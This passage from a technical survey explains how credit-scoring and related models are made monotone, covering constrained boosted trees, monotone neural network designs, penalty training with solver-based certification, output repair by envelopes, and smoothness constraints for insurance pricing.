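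The last two steps only rearrange the model, so it is monotone as a whole even though its parts may not be. The remainder of a joint term rises with an input for some values of the other input and falls for others, and a single curve may dip where the joint terms offset the dip. A reviewer therefore has to add the terms together before checking monotonicity. In two simulations where the true relationships were monotone, these models predicted about as well as EBMs, which had small violations of monotonicity.

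### What one sign per input leaves out

LightGBM and CatBoost accept constraints only on numeric inputs. A lender can turn a category into a number, but the software doesn't check whether the order of the numbers means anything. In a tutorial notebook dated 2017 to 2020, Hall trained a constrained XGBoost model on the Taiwanese credit-card data and set the direction of the constraint on each of the 23 inputs by the sign of that input's correlation with default. Sex was coded as 1 for men and 2 for women, and its correlation was −0.04, so the model could never rate a woman as riskier than an otherwise identical man. Hall also prevented the model from raising the risk as the April bill grew, based on a correlation of −0.005.

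The standard setting also can't express a pairwise ordering, such as a rule that a 60-day delay must count for at least as much as a 30-day one. A lender can get round this by replacing the separate counts for each length of delay with the number of payments at least 30, at least 60 and at least 90 days late, and constraining risk never to fall as any of these rises. If Colin pays his third late bill at once, his three counts are 3, 2 and 1. If he waits another month, they are 3, 3 and 1, so waiting can't lower his estimated risk. This gives the strong form of pairwise monotonicity, provided that the model doesn't also use the original counts.

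Inputs calculated from other inputs, such as credit utilisation, can undo a constraint, and some software creates them automatically. *Monotonicity Constraints*, a guide to H2O.ai's automated modelling software, advises users who want a monotone model to turn off inputs that the software creates by combining others. If the software adds the ratio of loan size to income, for example, that ratio needs its own constraint, or a higher income could still increase the estimated risk.

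Even when every input is constrained in a sensible direction, a model can lower a borrower's estimated risk after another late payment. Suppose a model uses the number of late payments and their average delay, and estimated risk must never fall as either rises. A borrower who has paid one bill 90 days late now pays another 30 days late. The number of late payments rises from one to two, but the average delay falls from 90 days to 60, so the estimated risk may fall. Replacing the average with the total number of days late solves this problem, because another late payment always increases both inputs.

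## Neural networks that are monotone by construction

A monotonicity constraint on a neural network has to apply to its weights or to the way it combines them because, unlike a decision tree, the network has no splits to check one by one. Several designs do this, and they guarantee monotonicity whatever parameter values training produces. They differ in which functions they can represent, how many parameters they need and how easy they are to train.

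### Non-negative weights

The oldest method allows no negative weights in a unit's weighted sum and requires that the unit's activation, the function applied to that sum, never decrease as the sum increases. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, trace this method to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang.

Suppose a layer computes σ(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b holds a constant for each unit (its bias) and σ is the activation. The proof takes two lines:

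If x ≤ x′ on every input and W has no negative entries, then Wx + b ≤ Wx′ + b.

Because σ never falls, σ(Wx + b) ≤ σ(Wx′ + b).

The outputs of each layer are therefore in the same order as its inputs, and so is the final score.

Most credit models also have free inputs, which have no required direction. Runje and Shankaranarayana give each input a code of 1, −1 or 0, much as the boosted-tree libraries do. In the first layer, the network replaces each weight w by |w| for code 1 and by −|w| for code −1, and leaves it unchanged for code 0. From the second layer on, every weight must be non-negative, because the signals there already mix ordered and free inputs. Alternatively, any ordinary network can process the free inputs first, and its outputs then join the ordered inputs. A free input such as the age of an account can then change how much a missed payment counts, but not the direction of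 its effect.

As with boosted trees, the guarantee covers a single score, not a choice among several classes.

### Why ReLU units cannot level off

The most common activation today is ReLU, which computes max(z, 0). It is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as z increases. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and so is ReLU applied to a convex function. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is therefore convex however many layers it has.

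In lending, this would require each further missed payment to count for at least as much as the one before. Real data often show the opposite. In Chen and Ye's additive model, for example, a second delay of 60 to 89 days added far less than the first.

The simplest curve that such a network can't fit is min(x, 1), a benefit that grows until x reaches 1 and then stops. Its values at 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1. A convex function g must satisfy g(1) ≤ (g(0) + g(2))/2. If g is never more than e away from the three values, then

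1 − e ≤ (e + 1 + e)/2, so e ≥ 1/4.

The straight line 0.25 + 0.5x has an error of 1/4 between 0 and 2. A network with a million ReLU units and non-negative weights cannot do better on that range.

S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid avoid the problem because they flatten out at both ends, but they make these networks hard to train. Training uses the slope of the activation curve to adjust the weights, and when all the weights are non-negative, signals tend to push units onto the flat parts of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, add that a network with these activations can only produce outputs within fixed limits, so it cannot continue a trend beyond the range of its training data.

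### Mirrored units

Runje and Shankaranarayana's repair is to give some of the units a mirror image of ReLU, min(z, 0), which equals −max(−z, 0). It never falls either, so the two-line proof still holds, but it bends the other way. One such unit is enough for the example:

min(x, 1) = 1 + min(x − 1, 0).

A single layer with both kinds of unit still can't produce a curve that is flat, then rises, then is flat again. Neither kind ever contributes a negative slope. As x increases, the combined slope of the ReLU units never falls, and that of the mirrored units never rises. If the curve starts flat, the mirrored units therefore contribute no slope from there rightward. If it also ends flat, the ReLU units contribute none from there leftward, so the curve can't rise in between. Runje and Shankaranarayana therefore add a third activation that is flat at both ends. When built from ReLU, it limits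 z to the range from −1 to 1.

Sartor and colleagues showed that the third activation is unnecessary if the other two alternate from layer to layer. For example, max(min(x − 1, 0) + 1, 0) is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and is 1 for larger x. Multiplying x by a large number makes this ramp close to a step.

They also found that ordinary ReLU units are enough if every weight is non-positive instead of non-negative and the number of layers is even. Each layer reverses the order, so an even number of layers preserves it. The example becomes min(x, 1) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), with a weight of −1 into the unit and another −1 out of it.

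Their final design has no sign constraint at all. A layer computes

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero, and W⁻ does the same for the negative ones. The first term can't fall as x rises. Neither can the second, because σ(−x) doesn't rise and the weights that multiply it are negative. Training can therefore give any weight either sign, and the sign decides which way the curve bends. Sartor and colleagues could start training from the standard settings of the software, which the older recipe often doesn't allow.

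Networks with this guarantee may still fit the data less closely. In a test in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), a network that learned the ordering during training fitted the data more closely than Sartor's design. The trained network also had no violations on a dense grid of points in any of ten runs, although this does not rule out violations between those points.

### FICO's signed nodes

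FICO describes a version of the sign constraint for its credit models. Each node, including each input, has a polarity of +1, −1 or 0, and the output always has +1. The weight of a connection must be positive if its two nodes have the same polarity and negative if they have opposite polarities. A polarity of 0 leaves the weight unconstrained. In FICO's example, the ratio of payment to balance enters a hidden node with a weight of −2.2, and that node enters the score with a weight of −1.7. The two negatives cancel, so the score rises with the ratio.

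After each round of training, the software re-estimates the polarities of the hidden nodes. How much the polarities expand what the network can represent depends on the activation function, which FICO describes only as monotonic. With an S-shaped curve such as tanh, −1.7 × tanh(−2.2v) equals 1.7 × tanh(2.2v), so the network can represent only what the 1993 recipe already could. With ReLU, a node with polarity −1 acts as a mirrored unit, which allows new curves.

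FICO also says that its method "guarantees the best fit model" because it uses gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this for neural networks, since it can stop at a solution short of the best one. The company publishes no accuracy figures with this account.

### Maxima, minima and lattices

Min-max networks, which Sill introduced in the late 1990s, use neither ReLU nor S-shaped units. They compute many weighted sums with non-negative weights, put them in groups, take the lowest value in each group and then the highest of those:

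f(x) = max over groups k of [min over j in group k of (wₖⱼ · x + bₖⱼ)].

Minima and maxima preserve order, so the result is monotone. It can also be convex in some places and concave in others. For example, min(x, 1) needs only one group, containing x and the constant 1. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe these networks as very difficult to train and say that nobody uses them in practice. One reason training is difficult is that a single weighted sum determines the output for any given case, so training on that case adjusts only that sum, and some sums may never change. In 2024, Igel replaced the minima and maxima with smooth approximations, so that training on any case adjusts every sum.

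Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) present a more recent design from control engineering, the Max-Monotone Network, in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. They used it to prove that simulated systems, including an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables, never enter an unsafe state.

A lattice stores a value for each corner of the input space and interpolates between them. For two inputs that run from 0 to 1, the formula is

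f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)θ₀₀ + x₁(1 − x₂)θ₁₀ + (1 − x₁)x₂θ₀₁ + x₁x₂θ₁₁.

The output never falls as x₁ rises if and only if θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁, so training only has to maintain these inequalities between corner values. Pairwise orderings can also be written as inequalities between corners.

The number of corners in a lattice doubles with every input. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) describes this as the main obstacle when there are many inputs. A lattice on the 28 inputs of a widely used loan dataset would have about 268 million corners. The deep lattice networks of You and colleagues (2017) therefore combine many small lattices with separate curves for single inputs. Runje and Shankaranarayana still counted 29,949 parameters in a deep lattice network for the same loan data, compared with 177 in their own network, but they considered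 deep lattice networks the most widely used method in practice.

### Controlling the slope

Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, start from the slope instead of the score. They train a network g with any weights but only positive outputs, and add up its outputs along the ordered input:

f(x, z) = b(z) + ∫₀ˣ g(t, z) dt.

Here x is the ordered input, z is the other inputs, and b can be any function of z. The slope of f in x is g(x, z), which is positive by design.

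This is very flexible for one ordered input but awkward for several. Suppose x is missed payments and z includes debt. The estimated risk can then fall as debt rises, since both b and g may depend on debt in any way. A designer could give debt its own integral and add the two, but then the effect of a missed payment can't depend on debt. The integral also has no simple formula, so the software has to run g at many points for every prediction. If it uses too few points, the approximate integral may fall as missed payments increase, even though the exact one would rise.

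Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, instead limit how fast a network can change and add a straight line that is steep enough to outweigh any fall:

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the ordered inputs), where |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ λ Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

When one ordered input rises by d, g can fall by at most λd and the linear term adds exactly λd, so their sum cannot fall. The team developed the underlying network to classify particle decays at CERN, where limiting its rate of change also makes the results robust to small measurement errors.

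The same limit prevents steep rises, because the slope of f in an ordered input can't exceed 2λ. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that such a network can't learn a relationship steeper than its limit. Suppose a lender rescales the number of missed payments from 0–10 to 0–1. One missed payment is then a step of 0.1, and with λ = 1 it can raise the log-odds of default by at most 0.2. λ must be at least 4 to reproduce the increase of 0.8 that Chen and Ye found for a first delay of 30 to 59 days. Raising λ weakens the protection against small errors in every input.

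### Exponential weights and capped units

Kim and Lee's own network returns to the 1993 recipe, with two changes. It uses exp(w) as the weight, which is positive whatever value w takes, and it caps ReLU at 1, so that a unit can bend both ways:

h(x) = min(max(exp(w) · x + b, 0), 1).

Each layer has three kinds of unit. One kind handles the ordered inputs, a second handles the free inputs with ordinary weights, and a third passes information from the free inputs to the ordered side, never in the other direction. In a test with artificial data, training took about 20 seconds whether 1 or 20 of the inputs had an ordering.

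The cap causes the same problem as S-shaped units, because a unit that reaches 1 has no slope and stops learning. Exponentials make this more likely because they grow quickly. Kim and Lee therefore draw the starting values of w between −20 and 2, which puts most of the weights near zero, and adjust how the software updates inactive units.

They also tested how well the network resists noise by adding more and more random error to the outcomes. The true relationship rose with two of the five inputs. At the highest noise level, an ordinary network's error on new data was nearly seven times its error on the training data, while the constrained network's two errors were about equal. The constraint helped because the relationship it imposed was true in these data, which a lender can't take for granted.

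In an application outside lending, *Learning to Bound* (2026) trains networks to estimate an upper limit on a probability. The limit should never rise as evidence accumulates. Across 30 test problems, an ordinary network violated this requirement in 28.6% of the comparisons, and a network with exponential weights had no violations.

### A curve on every connection

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, has a learnable curve on each connection instead of a single weight, and each unit adds up the outputs of the curves that lead into it. A person can plot every curve, but in a network with several layers, an input affects the score through many of them.

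Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, make every curve rise. Each curve is a sum of fixed bumps spread along the input's range, and it is sure to rise if the height of each bump is greater than that of the one before. Training therefore sets the first height c₁ freely and computes the others as

cₖ = cₖ₋₁ + exp(ωₖ),

where ωₖ can be any number. An earlier version, MonoKAN, guaranteed the ordering only for some parameter values, so its training had to keep moving the parameters back into the permitted range. The new version has weak points too. It assumes that inputs stay within a fixed range, and very large exponentials can make the calculations unstable.

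On artificial data in which the output rose with all six inputs, an ordinary KAN had a median squared error of over 16,000, compared with 0.05 for the monotone KAN and 0.02 for Igel's smooth min-max network.

Krasnov and colleagues also study networks that condense each case into N numbers, or features, so that similar cases end up close together. They prove that if the groups of similar cases are round, some monotone network can reproduce the same groups with at most 2N features. This is possible because any smooth function on a limited range is the sum of a rising part and a falling part. Between −1 and 1, for example, x² is the sum of x² + 2x, which rises, and −2x, which falls. A monotone network can store x² + 2x and 2x as two rising features, whose difference is x².

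But this doesn't make a credit score more flexible, because recovering x² from the two features requires subtraction, which a monotone final layer can't perform.

### What universal approximation promises

Several of these designs are provably universal approximators, meaning that networks of that design can come as close as required to any continuous monotone function everywhere in a limited range of inputs. A lender that chooses such a design therefore doesn't rule out any continuous monotone relationship in advance.

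The number of layers required has fallen over time. Runje and Shankaranarayana's proof relies on a 2010 result by Daniels and Velikova that allows as many layers as there are inputs, which would be 28 for the loan data. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) proved that four layers are enough for any number of inputs and that two are not. The units in that proof switch from off to on at a threshold, so they are unsuitable for ordinary training. Sartor and colleagues extended the four-layer result to ReLU and its mirror image.

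Their proof constructs such a network. Suppose three cases should get scores of 2, 5 and 9. For each case, the first three layers build a unit that is on for cases that should score at least as high as that case and off for the rest. The last layer starts from 2, adds 3 if the second case's unit is on and adds 4 if the third's is on, so none of these weights is negative. The construction is possible because a case that should score higher than another must be higher on at least one input, so a weighted sum with non-negative weights can separate the two.

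But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this network, or that the network will be small. Mikulincer and Reichman also proved that for some monotone functions, the number of units a monotone network needs grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs, while a network with both positive and negative weights needs only polynomially many.

The proof builds on a known result about logic circuits, that some monotone functions need far more gates to compute without NOT gates than with them. Razborov proved this in 1985 for the problem of deciding whether a group can be split into pairs of people who get on. The answer is monotone because an extra friendship can never turn a yes into a no.

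Small networks do well on loan data, so credit risk presumably has a simpler structure than this pairing problem. A much larger network might still do better.

### Benchmark scores

Researchers usually compare these designs on the same few public data sets. Three of them involve yes-or-no predictions:

- whether 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended within two years, with orderings on 4 of 13 inputs
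- whether borrowers defaulted on 488,909 loans, with orderings on 5 of 28 inputs, such as income and past bankruptcies
- whether 303 patients had heart disease, with orderings on blood pressure and cholesterol

The newest comparison, by Krasnov and colleagues, leaves out the networks of Kim and Lee and of Sartor and colleagues. The table adds results for these networks, and for the older min-max and lattice networks, from the comparison by Sartor and colleagues. It shows the share of correct predictions on new cases.

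| Model | Reoffending | Loan default | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with constraints | 68.5% | 63.7% | – |
| Min-max, original | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% |
| Deep lattice | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% |
| Limited slope plus a line | 69.3% | 65.4% | 89.6% |
| Kim and Lee | 69.3% | 65.0% | 88% |
| Min-max, smooth | 69.5% | 65.4% | 88.5% |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% |
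| Monotone KAN | 69.6% | 65.5% | 89.6% |

The newest designs score highest, but the differences are too small to choose a model by. On the loan data, all the networks are within 0.6 percentage points of each other. On the heart disease data, if a fifth of the patients form the test set, each patient accounts for about 1.6 points, so the lead of Sartor's network over the monotone KAN is about three patients.

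The comparisons also depend on how much effort went into each model. For the oldest method, which makes all weights non-negative, Runje and Shankaranarayana cite a score of 67.3% on reoffending from earlier work. Sartor and colleagues report 69.3% for a version with sigmoid units, a score that equals or beats those of most newer designs. Much of the apparent progress may therefore come from better training. The XGBoost scores come from a 2020 paper and later papers reuse them unchanged, so they are weak evidence that monotone networks predict defaults better than constrained trees.

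The models differ much more in size than in accuracy. On the loan data, the network with a limited slope has 753 parameters and Kim and Lee's has 501, while the original min-max network has 29,000. All the models in the table are constrained, so these scores don't show how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

### Payment histories

All of these networks take a fixed list of inputs, but lenders also have month-by-month histories of balances and late payments. A recurrent network processes such a history one month at a time, updating a running summary, or state. Non-negative weights make this network monotone too, provided that the weights linking one month's state to the next are also non-negative. A credit bureau holds a patent on a network of this kind.

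An ordinary recurrent network can violate monotonicity in a way that a network without memory can't. Many recurrent networks learn when to discard earlier information, and how quickly they do so depends on the borrower's data. A new late payment could therefore erase the memory of a worse one.

Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, avoids this with a state made up of just two numbers. If xₜ is the amount overdue in month t, they are

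eₜ = α eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ) and mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ)).

The first number is a running total in which older months count for less, because α is between 0 and 1. The second is a record of the worst month so far. The functions g₁ and g₂ never decrease as their inputs rise, and neither does the function that computes the score from the two final numbers. If one history is at least as bad as another in every month, both of its numbers are at least as high after the first month and remain so after each update.

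Suppose α is 0.5, g₁ and g₂ leave their inputs unchanged, and the score is e + m, where a higher score means more risk. Over four months, Ruth's account is 0, 1, 0 and 0 payments behind, and Colin's is 0, 1, 0 and 1. Ruth ends with e = 0.25 and m = 1, so her score is 1.25. Colin ends with e = 1.25 and m = 1, so his score is 2.25.

The requirement excludes some summaries that lenders often use, such as the trend in card utilisation. An account that goes from 20% to 80% has a rising trend. If it had been at 80% all along, the trend would be flat, so a model that treats a rising trend as a warning could rate the account as lower risk even though it had carried more debt.

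Tan also measured how well the two-number state reproduces standard summaries. It reproduced totals with fading weights almost perfectly, with rank correlations above 0.996. The rank correlation was 0.924 for the longest run of consecutive bad months and only 0.628 for a summary tied to a particular part of the history. Adding a suitable monotone number to the state fixed each of these failures.

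In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), Tan tested such networks on five real credit datasets. The summaries the networks learned added nothing when the final model could use a large collection of unconstrained hand-made ones. They helped most when the test rules allowed only summaries that a person could audit.

Tan trained models on mortgages from a boom and tested them on mortgages from the financial crisis, when the default rate was seven times as high. On their own, the learned summaries sometimes improved the predictions and sometimes made them worse, depending on the random seed. Using two public economic series to set the rate of forgetting and other parts of the state raised the AUC by 0.006 to 0.013 on loans from Freddie Mac, a large US mortgage buyer. In an earlier test on loans from its counterpart Fannie Mae, the gain was larger, but giving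 the final model the same two series as ordinary inputs made its predictions worse.

The economic series can affect the state without breaking the ordering because they are the same for any two borrowers compared over the same months. The same proof holds for any given course of the economy.

### Language models

In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) applied a much weaker form of the approach to a language model, T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters. It alternates between attention layers, in which each word draws on the others, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. They constrained only the feed-forward layers, because attention has to let a word like "not" reverse the meaning of others.

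Each constrained layer measures a word's internal representation along a fixed set of directions, which might stand for properties such as severity. The layer updates the representation with a small network that has non-negative weights. If one representation is at least as high as another along every direction before the layer, it still is afterwards.

Cooper and colleagues wanted a model that is harder to disrupt, and tested it on summarising text. Attacks that insert or replace a few words to spoil the summary succeeded about 19% of the time, down from about 69%, while ordinary summaries got slightly worse.

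They don't claim that the whole model is monotone. Changing one word can shift attention to different words, and that shift can raise or lower the output. The words also enter the model without any built-in ranking, so "two convictions" doesn't start out higher than "one conviction" along any particular direction. A language model with these layers could still recommend bail for a defendant with two convictions and refuse it for an otherwise identical defendant with one.

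## Penalising violations in training and proving there are none

A lender can also train an ordinary neural network with a penalty for violating monotonicity, then try to prove that no violations remain. This does not restrict the network's form, but monotonicity is only guaranteed if the proof succeeds.

### The penalty and its gaps

Suppose a model's output f should never fall as the input x rises. Training normally minimises prediction error. With a penalty, it minimises

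prediction error + λ × average of max(0, −∂f/∂x).

Here ∂f/∂x is the slope of the output in x with all other inputs fixed. A slope of 2 adds nothing to the average, while a slope of −2 adds 2. The number λ sets how much violations matter compared with accuracy. If several inputs have an ordering, each gets its own penalty term.

The software can't calculate the slope everywhere, so it averages over a sample of points. This leaves gaps. Suppose x is a borrower's ratio of debt to income, from 0 to 1, and the network has learned

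f(x) = x + sin(20πx)/(10π).

The slope is 1 + 2cos(20πx), which equals 3 at every multiple of 0.1. If the software samples only those points, the penalty is zero. But the slope is −1 halfway between them, and the output falls across a third of the ratio's range. For instance, it drops from 0.061 to 0.039 as the ratio rises from 0.033 to 0.067.

Fresh random points at each training step would soon reveal these dips. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), which penalises wrong slopes in the prices of catastrophe bonds, defines the penalty as an average over every region of the inputs. If that average is exactly zero, there is no violation anywhere. But software has to estimate it from a finite sample, which can easily miss a small region when there are many inputs. A fault that covers a tenth of the range of each of six inputs takes up a millionth of the input space. With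 1,024 random points per step, training would sample it about once in 1,000 steps.

*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* reports the same difficulty in a test of convexity. Both the ordinary penalty and the paper's own method worked less well as the number of inputs grew, because the training points became sparser.

### Finding the smallest slope

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, close these gaps with a proof. A ReLU unit outputs zero when it is off and its weighted sum when it is on. A ReLU network therefore consists of linear pieces, and its slope at any point depends only on which units are on.

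A small invented network shows how this helps. Let x be an ordered input and y a free one, both between 0 and 1:

f(x, y) = 0.8 max(x, 0) − 0.5 max(x − y − 0.5, 0) − 0.4 max(x + y − 1.6, 0).

The first unit is on whenever x is positive. The other two give four combinations:

| Second unit | Third unit | Slope in x | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.8 | yes |
| on | off | 0.3 | yes |
| off | on | 0.4 | yes |
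| on | on | −0.1 | no |

Both units are on only if x − y exceeds 0.5 and x + y exceeds 1.6. Adding these conditions gives x > 1.05, which is outside the range. The smallest possible slope is therefore 0.3, so f never falls as x rises. If the 1.6 in the third unit were 1.4, both units would be on at x = 1 and y = 0.45, and the network would violate monotonicity there.

A network with 100 such units has up to 2^100 combinations, too many to list. Liu and colleagues instead give a solver a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver finds the smallest value of

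Σ aᵢwᵢzᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight from x into unit i, aᵢ is the weight from that unit to the output, and zᵢ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Linear conditions tie each zᵢ to the inputs, so that impossible combinations don't count. If the minimum is zero or more for every ordered input, the result is a certificate that the network has no violation in the stated range.

The solver saves time by calculating a lower bound for many combinations at once and discarding the group if it can't contain the minimum. It can also stop early, since a lower bound of zero or more is enough for a certificate.

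Training then alternates with attempts at a proof:

1. Train the network with λ = 1, drawing 1,024 new random points at each step.
2. Ask the solver for the smallest slope.
3. If the proof fails, multiply λ by 10 and train again.

Liu and colleagues square each term of the penalty. They found that squaring alone always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so they added a small positive constant b. But the formula they print, max(b, −∂f/∂x)², has no effect on slopes between −b and 0, which makes the problem worse. They presumably meant max(0, b − ∂f/∂x)², which pushes slopes slightly above zero. The solver would detect any remaining violation with either formula.

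Plotting the effect of each input separately doesn't prove that a network is monotonic. In a network trained with a penalty on the COMPAS data about defendants, Liu and colleagues found a defendant whose predicted risk rose with each of the four ordered counts when the other inputs stayed the same. Yet the network predicted a higher risk for a second record that had lower values for several of these counts and was otherwise identical. Each plot varied only one count, so none of them included the second record.

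The certified networks were right about reoffending in 68.8% of new cases and about loan default in 65.2%. Both scores were the highest in Liu and colleagues' comparison with six other kinds of monotone model, though several later networks that are monotone by construction have scored slightly higher. In four networks, 28% to 43% of the paths from an ordered input to the output had a negative effect that other paths outweighed, so a check of the weights' signs alone would have rejected all four.

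### Why proofs get expensive

The proof took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer for networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 whole-number variables.

Extra layers add variables quickly because the slope depends on every path through the network. A path contributes only if all its units are on, so the program needs a variable for each path. Three hidden layers of 20 units have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths, and Liu and colleagues say solvers would not finish such a problem within a time limit such as one hour.

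"Certified Monotonic Neural Networks" splits a deep network into blocks of two layers and proves that each block is monotone. If every block preserves the order, so does the whole network. The converse isn't true, since two blocks that each reverse the order preserve it together. To avoid rejecting monotone networks for this reason, the method applies the penalty to each block during training.

Deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. This was already known, but Wurm (2026) proves it more directly in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. A violation is therefore easy to confirm once someone has found it, but no method can quickly decide whether every network is monotone unless P = NP.

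Wurm's proof turns a logical formula with yes-or-no variables into a network g that is above zero somewhere if the formula has a solution and zero everywhere if it doesn't. He then adds an input t, from 0 to 1, and makes the output max(g(z) − t, 0). As t rises, the output stays at zero if the formula has no solution, but falls from a positive value for some z if it has one. Anyone who could quickly check whether such networks are monotone in t, meaning that the output never falls as t rises, could therefore also quickly tell whether the formulas have solutions.

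This result is about the hardest cases, and a trained credit model may be much easier to check. Wurm shows that the problem is at least as hard, and probably harder, for networks with S-shaped activations. Liu and colleagues can still certify some of these networks by replacing the slope of each S-shaped curve with a step function that bounds it.

### Repairing the answer

In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) leave the network unchanged and correct its answers when someone uses it. They first measured how common violations were in ordinary networks. For each test case, a solver searched for a version that differed only in the ordered inputs and whose output was in the wrong order relative to the original.

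| Prediction | Ordered inputs | Test cases with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy of a car | weight | 6.4% |
| Fuel economy of a car | weight, engine size and power | 54.7% |
| House price | number of rooms | 7.9% |
| House price | crime rate | 16.5% |
| Heart disease | blood pressure | 74.9% |
| Heart disease | blood pressure and cholesterol | 98.9% |
| Income | capital gains | 1.4% |
| Income | hours worked | 19.6% |

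(For income, a second table in the paper gives far more violations for capital gains than for hours worked, so the last two figures may be the wrong way round.)

These rates are high partly because the solver searched the whole range of the ordered inputs and counted any reversal, however small. The rates measure how many cases had a violation, but not how much the violations mattered.

The repair replaces the model's output with one from a monotone envelope. Suppose the bank's model gives applicants like Ruth and Colin these scores:

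| Missed payments | Original score | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| One (Ruth) | 640 | 655 | 640 |
| Two (Colin) | 655 | 655 | 640 |
| Three | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The upper envelope gives each applicant the highest score the model would give them if they had the same number of missed payments or more. With fewer missed payments, the applicant would get the maximum of a longer list of scores, so their score can't be lower. The lower envelope gives the lowest score the model would give them if they had the same number of missed payments or fewer.

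With a cutoff of 650, Ruth and Colin both get the loan under the upper envelope and neither gets it under the lower one. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope fits the training data better. Neither envelope is necessarily the closest monotone model to the original. Averaging the two would give both applicants 647.5 and halve the largest change, but both would be refused. A lender could reasonably choose the upper envelope instead, so that applicants don't lose out because of the model's mistake.

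If there are several ordered inputs, the solver has to search them together. Searching one at a time could miss a version that differs in two inputs, and the repaired outputs may still violate the ordering.

Repairing one answer is much easier than proving that the whole network is monotone, because the solver varies only the ordered inputs of a single case. A repair took a few seconds for the fuel-economy network, which had three layers of 12 units. Finding the worst violation anywhere in that network took 48 minutes for a single ordered input. But the bank has to run the solver for every applicant, and each repair takes longer as the network grows.

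Sivaraman and colleagues also use violations to improve the network. For each training case, the solver finds the worst violations, which are added as extra cases in the next round of training. In yes-or-no predictions, the extra cases get the same answer as the original, which pushes the network towards treating them alike. This reduced the number of test cases with a violation by 62% on average, but in the heart disease data, with monotonicity required in both inputs, the number only fell from about 60 to 40 out of 61 patients. The envelope is still needed to guarantee monotonicity, and it left accuracy on these data at about 85%.

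### Why additive models are easier to check

In an additive model, the slope of the score in one input doesn't depend on the other inputs. With ten inputs and 100 values of each, a checker needs to test 1,000 points on ten curves instead of 100^10 combinations.

Chen and Ye penalise violations when training their 2022 monotone neural additive model, in which a small neural network produces each curve. One penalty applies to curves that slope the wrong way. A second enforces weak pairwise monotonicity by comparing the slopes of two curves at the same value. For example, the curve for 60-day delays must be at least as steep as the curve for 30-day delays. The software raises the weight on each penalty and retrains the model until both penalties are zero.

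The paper calls the method certified, but the method checks the slopes only at evenly spaced points and relies on the curves being smooth. A proof also needs a bound on how fast the slope can change. If the points are h apart and the slope changes by at most K per unit of input, a slope of at least Kh/2 at every point rules out a negative slope between them. K is easy to bound here because each curve comes from a network with only two hidden units.

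Chen and Ye tested the model on the Taiwanese credit-card data and *Give Me Some Credit*, with these AUCs:

| Model | Taiwan | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.736 | 0.779 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Additive, unconstrained | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Additive, monotone | 0.792 | 0.800 |

The monotone model did as well as the ordinary network on both datasets. Its lead of 0.003 on the Taiwanese data is too small to mean much, given the 1,623 defaults in the test set.

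In the Taiwanese data, the penalty stopped predicted risk from falling with longer payment delays, but it didn't make risk rise. The curve for the September payment is almost flat beyond two months, so a customer eight months behind looks hardly riskier than one two months behind. Chen and Ye consider this wrong and suggest adding further constraints if the flatness matters to the lender.

### Smooth prices for car insurance

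Insurers often want prices to be smooth as well as monotone. A customer whose premium rises at age 41, falls at 42 and rises again at 43 will want an explanation. In *Smoothness and monotonicity constraints for neural networks using ICEnet*, Richman and Wüthrich (2024) penalise departures from both smoothness and monotonicity.

ICEnet makes copies of each real policy that differ in one input and runs the network on all of them. If the predicted number of claims falls where it should rise, ICEnet adds the size of the fall to the penalty. A second penalty squares the third differences between neighbouring predictions. Third differences are zero along a straight line or a parabola and large when the curve zigzags.

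The copies resemble the insurer's real customers more closely than random points from the whole input range do. For inputs with whole-number values, ICEnet can also compare every pair of neighbouring values, which leaves no gaps for the policies it checks. But it doesn't check combinations of the other inputs that are missing from the training data.

Richman and Wüthrich applied ICEnet to French motor insurance, with 610,206 policy records for training and about a tenth as many for testing. They required predicted claims to rise with population density, vehicle power and the bonus-malus score, which worsens after claims. They also smoothed how predictions varied with these three inputs and with the ages of the driver and the vehicle. This needed 383 copies of each record, about 234 million in all, but a training run took only about 12 minutes on a graphics processor.

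They measured error by Poisson deviance, a standard measure for counts, and averaged it over ten training runs:

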